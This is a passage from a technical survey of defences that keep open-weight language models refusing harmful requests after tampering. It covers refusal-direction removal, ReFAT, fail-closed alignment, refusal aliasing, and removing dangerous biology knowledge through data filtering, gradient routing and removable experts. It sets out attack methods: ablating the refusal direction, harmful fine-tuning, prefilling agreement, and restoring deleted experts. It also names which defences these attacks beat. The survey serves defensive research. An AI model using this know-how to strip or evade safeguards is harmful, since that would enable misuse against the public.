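The test should use the successful attack that needs the least training, identified over repeated runs, because a real attacker would look for the same thing. In most of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose over about the same stretch of training whether or not the model had a defence, which suggests that the defences multiplied the training needed by a factor not far above 1. But their training schedule suited a long attack, so the runs can't show the least training that would have been enough.

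Evaluators also have to convert the factor into money, time or skill. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If an attack on an undefended model costs \$2, a defence with a factor of 20 raises the price to \$40, which would deter almost nobody. The same factor would matter a great deal if the original attack cost \$50,000. Finding suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing time, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle it is.

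Once one person has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, everyone else only needs to download it, which shortens any delay the safeguards caused. Thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist, according to Casper and colleagues. The useful figure is therefore the time until the first capable attacker succeeds and shares the model, which may be much shorter than the time an average attacker would need.

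The effects of such a defence on honest users also matter. Tamirisa and colleagues showed that fine-tuning their biology-restricted model on economics could still raise its accuracy in that subject, from 59.7% to 64.7%. But they warn that the model might perform poorly if a user's fine-tuning data happened to include some of the restricted material.

Retraining is only one way to remove refusals. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. Erasing a refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, requires no fine-tuning, so a defence that only makes retraining harder gives no added protection against someone who can still erase that direction.

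## Training refusals to survive the loss of their own mechanism

Several teams remove a model's refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. They hope that losing the direction after release will then do little harm.

### Practising without the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) developed a method of this kind, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They had noticed that four jailbreaks all pushed a model's activations away from the refusal direction. When they reset the activity along that direction to the level that plain harmful requests produce, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Removing the direction could therefore simulate a jailbreak during training, with a fraction of the computation.

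ReFAT fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and removes the direction for a random share $p$ of them. For a request $x$ with refusal $y$, the average loss is

$$L = -p\,\log P(y \mid x,\ \text{direction removed}) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log P(y \mid x,\ \text{model intact}).$$

The model can make this loss small only by refusing whether or not the direction is present. ReFAT recalculates the direction every few steps because it changes as the weights are updated. The training also includes harmless requests with helpful answers so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

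The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded once Yu and colleagues had removed the direction.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Scores on MMLU changed by less than a point. With the direction removed, the ReFAT version of Llama still tended to open in a playful, willing tone, but then refused. Its refusals were less reliable when a jailbreak got it to use Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because they calculated the direction from requests in standard English.

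Other researchers have had less success with ReFAT. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparisons because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained eight models with ReFAT and found that it gave Qwen2.5 7B little or no protection. They were comparing it with their own defence and used ReFAT's default settings, so a better-tuned version might do better. A ReFAT model in TamperBench also failed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, which the method doesn't train against.

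DeepRefusal, a later method, removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training, and trains the model to return to refusing when its answer already begins with agreement. Coalson and Hong argue that both methods protect the refusal mechanism a model already has, and that a safer design would give the model several.

### Blocking every direction found so far

Their own method, *fail-closed alignment*, keeps a growing list of directions that the model has to do without. Each round has three steps:

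1. Search the current model for a direction that ends refusals when removed and causes them when added.
2. Add that direction to the list, and block everything on the list while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway.

Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds and kept the version that did best against jailbreaks of 50 separate harmful requests.

Suppose the first two directions found are the first two axes. Blocking both turns the activation (3, 4, 5) into (0, 0, 5), so the model has to base its refusal on the third number. Blocking only the second would leave (3, 0, 5), and the model could go back to relying on the first. Real directions can overlap, so the method first works out a set of perpendicular directions that covers the same space. With these as the columns of a matrix $Q$, blocking them all changes an activation $x$ to

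$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x.$$

The safety loss measures how unlikely the model finds a refusal while the directions are blocked. For a harmful request $x$ and a refusal made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$,

$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\ \text{directions blocked}).$$

The utility loss applies to harmless requests, with nothing blocked. It compares the model's predictions at each token with those of the original model:

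$$L_{\text{util}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Training minimises $L_{\text{safe}} + \lambda L_{\text{util}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. With $\lambda = 0$, jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2B succeeded 0.1% of the time, but the model answered only 41% of harmless requests. Coalson and Hong chose $\lambda = 1$.

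They also had each model write its own training answers. Attacks succeeded more often when they used answers from other sources instead, perhaps because the model was partly learning the style of those answers.

### Five models and six jailbreaks

The table gives attack success after each kind of training, averaged over six kinds of jailbreak. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs a model's activations in whatever way most encourages harmful answers, and trains the model to resist.

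| Model | No defence | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 10.9% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Average | 28.4% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The lead over LAT is only 0.44 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero ($p = 0.051$). That interval accounts for the choice of test requests but not of models or jailbreaks, so the real uncertainty is larger. LAT did better on two of the five models.

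Fail-closed training has a clearer advantage on harmless requests, where its models answered 88.5%, compared with 77.6% for LAT. The 88.5% is an average over two kinds of request. The models answered about 97% of ordinary requests, almost as many as before training, but the rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 92% to 80%. In Llama-2, it fell from 72% to 46%. The test used only 50 of these dangerous-sounding questions, from the same public set as 200 of the training examples, so the rate on unfamiliar questions may be lower.

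More than two-fifths of the 1.6% comes from using one jailbreak, which scrambles the words of a request, against Gemma 2 9B. It succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 82% against the undefended model, while LAT and DeepRefusal stopped it completely. Coalson and Hong suggest that this Gemma is capable enough to decode the scrambled request. But the jailbreak worked only 3% of the time on Qwen2.5 14B, which is larger.

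The method offers much less protection against someone who can write the first few words of the model's answer. When the answer began with agreement, Llama-3 went on to give harmful content at least 83.5% of the time, although it had the best results of the five models against jailbreaks. The other four did better, and the average rate of harmful answers across all five fell from 49.6% without the defence to 21.7% with it. Unlike DeepRefusal's training, fail-closed training includes no practice at recovering from a bad start.

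Attackers also succeed more often when they keep trying. After up to 7,200 random variations of each request, the attack success rate reached 14% on the defended Llama-2 and 12% on the defended Gemma 2 2B, compared with 98% and 82% on the undefended models.

Coalson and Hong repeated the main comparison with DeepRefusal on a newer model, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B. Jailbreaks succeeded slightly less often against the DeepRefusal version (0.7%) than against the fail-closed version (1.9%). But the DeepRefusal version answered only 38% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, while the fail-closed version answered all of them.

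### Whether the directions back each other up

Low attack success doesn't prove that a model has backups, since LAT achieves nearly the same rate and isn't designed to build them. Coalson and Hong therefore removed the ten listed directions from the finished Llama-3 one by one, without restoring any. Attack success on plain harmful requests rose from 0% to 1%. When they did the same to a version whose training had blocked only the latest direction in each round, attack success climbed steadily to 97%.

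The second version has structural redundancy without functional redundancy. Five of its ten directions, when added individually, each made it refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. The properly trained model also had five such directions, so a test that only added directions would have shown little difference between the two.

The 1% is less impressive because, although the test requests were new, the tenth round of training had blocked these same ten directions. Coalson and Hong also didn't identify what kept the model refusing with all ten blocked, so they couldn't test whether the model would fall back on those ten directions if that mechanism failed.

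Searching the finished model for a new direction is a harder test. Coalson and Hong did this in four of the models, using two search methods and removing one new direction at a time. The table gives attack success averaged over the two methods.

| Model | No defence | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 65.0% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 92.5% | 37.5% | 26.8% | 8.5% |
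| Gemma 2 2B | 92.0% | 46.8% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.0% | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

Fail-closed training averaged 2.5% over the four models, better than any other defence in the study. This is stronger evidence than the jailbreak results that fail-closed training changes how refusal works inside the model, because LAT nearly matched it on jailbreaks but often did far worse here.

Llama-3's 8.5% is the average of 0% for one search method and 17% for the other. With the second method, removing a single new direction did more damage than removing all ten old ones, which left the model still refusing almost everything. Two simpler defences did slightly better against the same method, at 13.5% and 16%. Coalson and Hong didn't report removing several new directions together. In Winninger's Qwen3 8B, that did far more damage than removing one.

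The training also seems to protect against the loss of neurons. In three of four undefended models, removing safety neurons raised attack success to at least 85% while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by less than 8%. The fail-closed models typically lost about 19% of their accuracy before attack success reached 85%. For Llama-3, it rose only to 78%, after the model had lost nearly 25% of its accuracy. The experiment judged answers by their opening words, which can count gibberish as a successful attack, so the attack success reported for the trained models may be too high.

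### Five directions that barely respond

After ten rounds of training, harmful requests activated each of Llama-3's first five directions two to three times as strongly as harmless requests did. Neither kind of request activated directions six to ten much, so the training had evidently not produced ten equal backups.

Coalson and Hong suggest, but didn't test, that by the later rounds the model was refusing through some nonlinear mechanism. For example, it might refuse when either of two signals is strong, a rule that no single direction can represent.

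Another possibility is that the search had little left to find. Each round adds its best candidate to the list even if removing that candidate no longer stops the model from refusing. A candidate also counts as new even if it is almost identical to a mixture of the old ones. This explanation fits the results for Gemma 2 2B, where attack success stopped falling after about the seventh round.

The five active directions also show a mild common-cause failure, in which a single attack weakens them all. One automated attack weakened all five by 10% to 15%, and two other attacks weakened the first two directions by more than half and the rest by 25% to 45%. Coalson and Hong report that no jailbreak suppressed all five at once, which is true if suppressing a direction means silencing it. Enough activity remained for the model to refuse nearly every time, although a jailbreak designed to weaken all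 five might succeed more often.

None of the models in these experiments reasons at length before answering. Coalson and Hong warn that reasoning models may refuse differently, and that the method might not apply to them directly.

### Why refusal depends on so few directions

Ordinary training concentrates refusal, and fail-closed training then spreads it out. In August 2026, Labunets attributed the concentration to repeated openings in the training refusals, arguing that such refusals all change the model in much the same way.

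The argument uses a quantity called *stable rank*, which measures how many directions a set of arrows is spread over, counting weaker directions as less than one. For a matrix $M$ whose directions have strengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ (its singular values),

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\max_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

Imagine a table with a row for each training refusal and a column for each possible first word. Each row has a 1 under the word that the refusal starts with and a 0 everywhere else. Rows with different first words are at right angles, and the squared strength of each direction is the number of refusals that start with that word. If $N$ is the number of refusals and $c_k$ the number that start with word $k$,

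$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k}.$$

If 80 of 100 refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 100/80, or 1.25, whether the other 20 share one opening or have 20 different ones. With five equally common openings, the largest count is 20 and the stable rank is 5. A developer who wants to raise the stable rank therefore has to make the most common opening rarer, since adding a few unusual refusals to the data will do very little.

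These openings affect the model through the gradient. At the last layer, the gradient for refusal $i$ is

$$g_i = \sum_k p_{ik}\, w_k - w_{r_i},$$

where $w_k$ is the model's vector for word $k$, $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gives that word, and $r_i$ is the refusal's actual first word. Training moves the activation against the gradient, and so towards the vector for that first word. If nearly every refusal starts with "I", nearly every example pushes the activation in the same direction.

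The formula for stable rank is exact for the table of first words, but the model's predictions and its other layers could distort the pattern. Labunets tested this in OLMo-2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. In one experiment, Labunets took 80 harmful requests that the model normally refuses with an answer starting with "I" and paired them with between one and 16 different openings. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings. It was also about twice as high in the middle layer, which Labunets used to find the refusal direction, as in the last layer, so the effect of varied openings did not fade as the gradients passed back through the model.

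A second experiment grouped existing requests by how varied their refusals were. Removing the refusal direction did slightly less damage in the more varied groups. But the groups contained different requests, so some other difference between them might explain the result.

The third experiment avoids this problem. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings, and compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Removing the refusal direction ended fewer refusals in the copies trained with more varied openings.

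This is fairly good evidence that varying how refusals begin helps, at least in one very small model. It is weaker evidence that the model has backup refusal mechanisms, because Labunets removed only one direction at a time. Labunets doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

The two approaches might work together. Coalson and Hong trained each model on its own refusals, which probably begin in much the same way. Neither paper tests whether fail-closed training would work better with more varied refusals.

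### Safety in the first stage of training

The methods so far all change a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to continue text. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether refusals last better when developers build safety into pretraining itself. They removed one direction from each of six versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, and compared the results.

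| Pretraining data | Effect of removing the direction |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Lost refusals |
| Only text rated safe | Lost refusals |
| Safe text, and unsafe text rewritten as educational material | Lost many refusals |
| The same, with labels marking harmful material | Small change |
| The same, with example refusals instead of labels | Reduced loss |
| The same, with both labels and example refusals | Smallest change |

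Before the removal, the version whose only addition was rewritten text refused more harmful requests than any other version. Its high refusal rate did not show how easily it would lose those refusals.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, and that combining several kinds of safety data spreads refusal through the model. Their comparison doesn't directly test the first claim, because none of the six versions was trained on example refusals without the filtered and rewritten text. The closest comparison is the ordinary SmolLM2, which also lost many refusals.

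The differences between the better versions are uncertain too. Each model received only 50 harmful requests, so a refusal rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

The versions that kept their refusals may also have faced a weak test because of how Agnihotri and colleagues chose the direction. They subtracted the average activation of each group of requests, harmful and harmless, from the activations in that group, then found the direction along which the activations still varied most. This discards the difference between the two averages, which most other studies use to find the refusal direction. Qwen3 14B lost no refusals in this study, but Winninger also found that model hard to disable with one direction, so its result is probably not just an artefact.

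### Hiding the direction

A model can also pass a removal test because the test removed the wrong thing. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, proposes a defence that relies on this, called AMRA. It edits the weights so that refusal-related activity appears as small random signals, or aliases. It then corrects the later parts of the model so that they respond to an alias as they would have to the original signal. Someone who compares activations on harmful and harmless requests should then find a misleading direction, and removing it should do less damage.

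Truong measured the results with a refusal score that is higher when a model leans more towards refusing. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction lowered the score from 7.1 to −16.0 without AMRA and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. The defence helped, but the model still lost most of its tendency to refuse. AMRA also lowered its arithmetic score from 56% to 34%. In Llama-3 8B, AMRA did little damage and raised the refusal score after removal from 5.7 to 7.8. But the undefended Llama's score was still well above zero, which suggests that the removal hadn't worked very well on it. Truong tested only one way of removing refusals, and chose AMRA's settings partly by how well they resisted removal.

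Brugere and colleagues later found that AMRA's low harmfulness in Qwen2.5 7B came with badly degraded answers, only about half of them coherent. To keep damaged models from looking safe, they rank defences by

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\right),$$

where directness is the share of replies that answer the question asked. A model with a harm score of only 0.05 that writes coherently half the time can score no more than 0.475.

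Brugere and colleagues' own defence, INSEP, trains a model until its activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, while penalising any change in which requests it refuses. It had the best average score on all eight models in their tests. Like AMRA, INSEP makes the direction harder to find, but it also requires the model to keep refusing by some other means. Those means might still include a direction that a better search could find. Brugere and colleagues did not try optimising a new direction on the finished model, the kind of search that raised attack success to 17% in the fail-closed Llama-3.

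Hiding a mechanism doesn't protect it against accidents, because a hardware fault or a careless merge can damage it without anyone finding it. Truong acknowledges that AMRA doesn't strengthen refusal itself. AMRA might make accidental loss more likely, since the later layers can process an alias correctly only while their corrections stay intact, and compression or fine-tuning could disturb the alias or the corrections. Real backups should help with accidents as well as attacks. But Coalson and Hong tested their models against jailbreaks and deliberate removal, so it is still unknown whether fail-closed refusals would survive 4-bit rounding or a customer's fine-tuning any better than ordinary ones.

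## Separating dangerous knowledge from the rest of the model

Fail-closed training and similar methods are meant to keep a damaged model refusing. Developers can also limit the harm a model does once it has stopped refusing. A model that never learned how to make a virus spread more easily can't explain how to do it, even if somebody has erased its refusal direction.

This argument depends on four premises:

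1. The harm requires special knowledge. Writing a threatening letter takes little that a model doesn't need for any other letter, so missing knowledge can't replace refusal there.
2. Developers can take the dangerous knowledge away without losing much of the useful knowledge next to it.
3. The knowledge stays away when somebody retrains the model.
4. The user can't easily supply it, for example by pasting a scientific paper into the prompt.

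Where all four hold, missing knowledge is a good backup for refusals, because most things that weaken refusals wouldn't restore the knowledge. For example, a flipped bit might disable a refusal mechanism, but it won't give the model knowledge of virology.

Dangerous knowledge is hardest to separate from neighbouring knowledge in biology. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, point out that general biology includes much of what a person needs to know to build a biological weapon. If a developer removes only the text about weapons, the model may work out the rest from ordinary biology, but removing all biology makes the model useless to biologists. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily damage others, and hope only for a better trade-off between removing the dangerous ability and keeping the useful ones.

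### Measuring separation

A model is *modular* with respect to an ability if removing one part takes away that ability and little else. Showing this requires measuring both the target ability and the model's other abilities.

For biology, researchers often use WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, so Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, calculate the share of knowledge removed as

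$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{score before} - \text{score after}}{\text{score before} - 25}.$$

A model whose score falls from 83% to 54% has lost half of its margin over random guessing. But in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a score in the forties may reflect no knowledge of the subject. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a version of the test in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

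### What training separates by itself

Ordinary training sometimes produces modules that nobody planned. The "safety experts" in mixture-of-experts models are a weak example, since switching them off left most refusals in place. Orgad, Wei and colleagues reported a clearer example in April 2026 in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks.

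Setting at most one weight in 100,000 to zero made the models' answers to jailbreaks far less harmful. Most other abilities survived, with the largest loss in following instructions. Zeroing the same number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. Weights the researchers identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for unrelated kinds, such as hate speech.

To test whether the pruned models were simply refusing more, Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal and made each answer begin with agreement. The table shows how much of the harmfulness the pruning still removed, depending on how many points of accuracy on trivia questions they allowed the models to lose.

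| Model | Harmfulness before pruning (0 to 1) | Removed, losing up to 5 points | Removed, losing up to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.79 | 82% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 95% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.66 | 91% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 12% | 40% |
| OLMo-3 7B, after example answers | 0.60 | 39% | 39% |
| OLMo-3 7B, after preference training | 0.64 | 83% | 94% |
| OLMo-3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 73% | 96% |

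In Llama, Qwen and the later versions of OLMo-3, writing harmful answers therefore depends on something other than not refusing. In Mistral, which had no explicit safety training, and in the earliest OLMo-3 version shown, the benefit came mostly from extra refusals and largely disappeared without them.

The change in OLMo-3 came when its developers trained it to prefer good answers over bad ones. Orgad and colleagues suggest that safety training first teaches a model to refuse and later concentrates the mechanism for producing harmful answers in a small set of weights. They acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could separate the effect of this kind of training from the effect of more training in general.

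The pruning did not remove dangerous knowledge. The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful. Fine-tuning them on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, although some had the right form but no usable content. Orgad and colleagues also used trivia questions to try to prune factual knowledge. The models' trivia scores and their ability to write harmful answers fell roughly together, so the facts were not in a separate module.

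Pruning also had side effects. When refusal was disabled, the pruned models often answered harmful requests with gibberish, such as one letter repeated. The pruned Llama with refusal intact refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, compared with 2% before pruning. It was also no safer than the original against a prompt containing 16 invented examples of an assistant complying (0.25 for the pruned model and 0.22 for the original), though it was safer when the prompt contained more examples.

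### Leaving the material out

If training doesn't put dangerous facts in a separate module, a developer can try to keep the model from learning them. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering weapons-related biology out of the data.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for words from a list that a language model compiled from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these words, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the remaining documents and selects which to keep. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

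In the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list had flagged. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of what it removed was hazardous. The filtered models still did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of other subjects, but they scored no better than chance on the version of the hazard test that didn't show the answer choices.

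O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. They report that the models substantially resisted this fine-tuning throughout, whereas defences added after training usually fail within several hundred steps.

Each attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and an attacker could run one for longer. But the attacker also needs a large collection of suitable text. Attackers mostly don't need this to overcome defences against retraining, because those defences leave the knowledge in the model.

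Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a defence that trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on dangerous material. A customer who fine-tunes a filtered model on company records is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology to the training data, expecting it to help, but it often raised the filtered models' hazard scores. They suspect that text which merely sounded like biology taught the models to exploit patterns in the test.

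### Choosing where a model stores what it learns

Filters miss some dangerous passages, such as those inside otherwise harmless documents, and a model can learn from every one that gets through. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this by having the model learn the dangerous material in a part of the network that the developer can later delete.

Gradient routing multiplies each text's gradient, which determines how the weights change, by a *mask*. In simplified form, the update to weight $\theta_j$ after text $x$ is

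$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\, g_j(x),$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient, $\eta$ the size of the step and $m_j$ the mask. If $m_j$ is 1 the weight learns from the text, and if it is 0 the weight stays as it was. For text about viruses, a developer could set the mask to 0 everywhere except in a small reserved group of neurons. After training, the developer deletes that group.

Routing can also catch dangerous text that nobody labelled, which a developer who only removed labelled text would miss. Once the reserved neurons have learned about viruses, they become active on any passage about viruses and help the model predict it. That leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less from the passage. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. In one demonstration, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the activations, and that number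 also came to represent Oregon, Texas and other states.

One test of deletion used a very small model trained on children's stories, with stories about trees as the forbidden material. Routing removed more than filtering did when some of those stories had no label, but filtering was the most resistant to retraining when every story was labeled correctly. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew as more text was routed.

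A test on a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, shows why both measurements matter. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology into a reserved region and deleted it. The model's prediction error rose by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the region was not a module by the definition above. A short round of fine-tuning on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. After further retraining on two hazardous documents, the model's error was 0.18 above the original on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text, which is a real but small separation.

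### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a stricter version, *selective gradient masking*. Cloud and colleagues had masked gradients as they passed back through the activations, which disturbs learning elsewhere and still lets some forbidden text change ordinary weights. Shilov and colleagues calculate all the gradients normally and discard those for the weights that a text may not change. They reserve some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the dangerous knowledge, and sort the training text into three groups.

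| Training text | What runs | Reserved weights learn? | Other weights learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | Whole model | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled safe | Model with reserved weights set to zero | No | Yes |

The model has to predict the safe text without the reserved weights, which prepares it for their deletion. When training ends, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

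To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the dangerous knowledge. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens. They define *leakage* as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{tokens an ordinary model would need}}{\text{unlabelled tokens seen}} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

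Leakage with a filter is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. When the dangerous knowledge was separated instead, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This trend is encouraging, but commercial models are thousands of times larger.

A second experiment trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. At the same level of general ability, masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, even when the filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

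Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on biology until they predicted biology text as well as a model that had learned it normally. The table also includes RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's activations on forbidden text.

| How the biology was removed | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
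| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker had to train the masked model on about two-thirds of that amount for it to catch up. No method of this kind can do much better, because a model can still learn a subject it has never seen.

The models were too small to answer WMDP questions, so all these results are based on prediction error. It is unknown how far they apply to a model that can plan an experiment.

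*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects. It adds a small extra MLP for each subject to every layer, and each text's label determines which subject's MLPs learn from it. The developer can then switch subjects on or off for different users, which approximates having five separately filtered models. A hospital might get virology while the public doesn't. But a switch, like a filter, can fail open. A software error could turn virology on for everyone, which can't happen with a copy from which the developer has deleted the virology MLPs.

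### Moving knowledge into removable experts

All these methods require training a model from scratch. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues described a way to treat mixture-of-experts models that already exist, called REX. It has four main steps:

1. Add eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones, while the model learns to send hazardous text to the new experts.
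3. Delete the new experts.
4. Use RMU to clean up what remains.

The table shows results for versions of Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights. Jin and colleagues gave the last three versions ordinary fine-tuning on a further 250 million tokens, after removing the life sciences from the data.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Biology hazard score | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
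| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Cleanup only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Cleanup only, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| Deleted and cleaned, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Cleaned, fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deletion plus cleanup removed 87% of the model's above-chance hazardous knowledge and 9% of its general knowledge, a fairly clean separation. The final model scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original. The paper's abstract reports a loss of less than 3 points because it compares the final model with a version that has the new experts put back, which had already lost 2.3 points.

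Deleting the experts had less effect than the headline result suggests. Without the cleanup, the model still scored 62.9%, so much of the knowledge was also stored in the remaining weights. Developers want redundancy in a refusal mechanism, but here it makes the dangerous knowledge harder to remove.

The deleted experts still held nearly all of the dangerous knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a developer can offer the full version to approved researchers. The developer also needs to guard the deleted experts, because anyone who stole them could put them back into the public model.

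How much of the knowledge returns after retraining depends on who does the retraining. In the test reported in the abstract, the score rose from 32.4% to only 42.8%, but the new experts were present during the fine-tuning and absorbed most of what the model relearned, and Jin and colleagues then deleted them. Only the developer can do this. Somebody who downloads the public model doesn't have these experts, so their situation is closer to the test in which the score rose back to 63.0%. That is still much better than the result with cleanup alone, where the score returned to 78.8%.

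The fine-tuning data contained no life sciences, so the 30-point rise probably means that the model still had the knowledge and that fine-tuning made it easier to reach. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed no such rise after training on unrelated text, though the two teams used different models and data. Retraining on hazardous biology would presumably restore more of the knowledge.

REX also shows how hard it is to avoid damaging neighbouring subjects. The ten biology and health subjects in MMLU make up 15% of its questions but account for 57% to 75% of the lost accuracy in the three models that Jin and colleagues tested. In Intern-S2, one of the three, cleanup alone left the score on those subjects at 85.8%, while deletion plus cleanup cut it to 68.2%. However, the version with cleanup alone regained almost all of its hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning, so in these results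 the longer-lasting removal also did more damage to legitimate biology.

Hacking knowledge was easier to separate in Qwen3.5. The model's score on a similar test of cybersecurity fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, while its MMLU score fell by 1.7 points. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the reduced model directly, its cybersecurity score rose only to 35.9%. In Gemma 4, the same treatment cut a school mathematics score from 71.4% to 53.6%, although later fine-tuning recovered most of the loss.

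### When the user supplies the knowledge

A model that lacks a fact can still use it once somebody provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers and posed them to models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient masking to have the same weakness.

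Someone who already has the right paper may not need the model much. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about search tools, which a person could use without the model. This argument is weaker if the model can combine and explain papers that the person couldn't understand alone. The multiple-choice questions O'Brien and colleagues use barely test that skill.

Circuit breaking covered this gap, since models with that defence resisted answering even when given the abstract. Circuit breaking and filtering therefore fail in different circumstances, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

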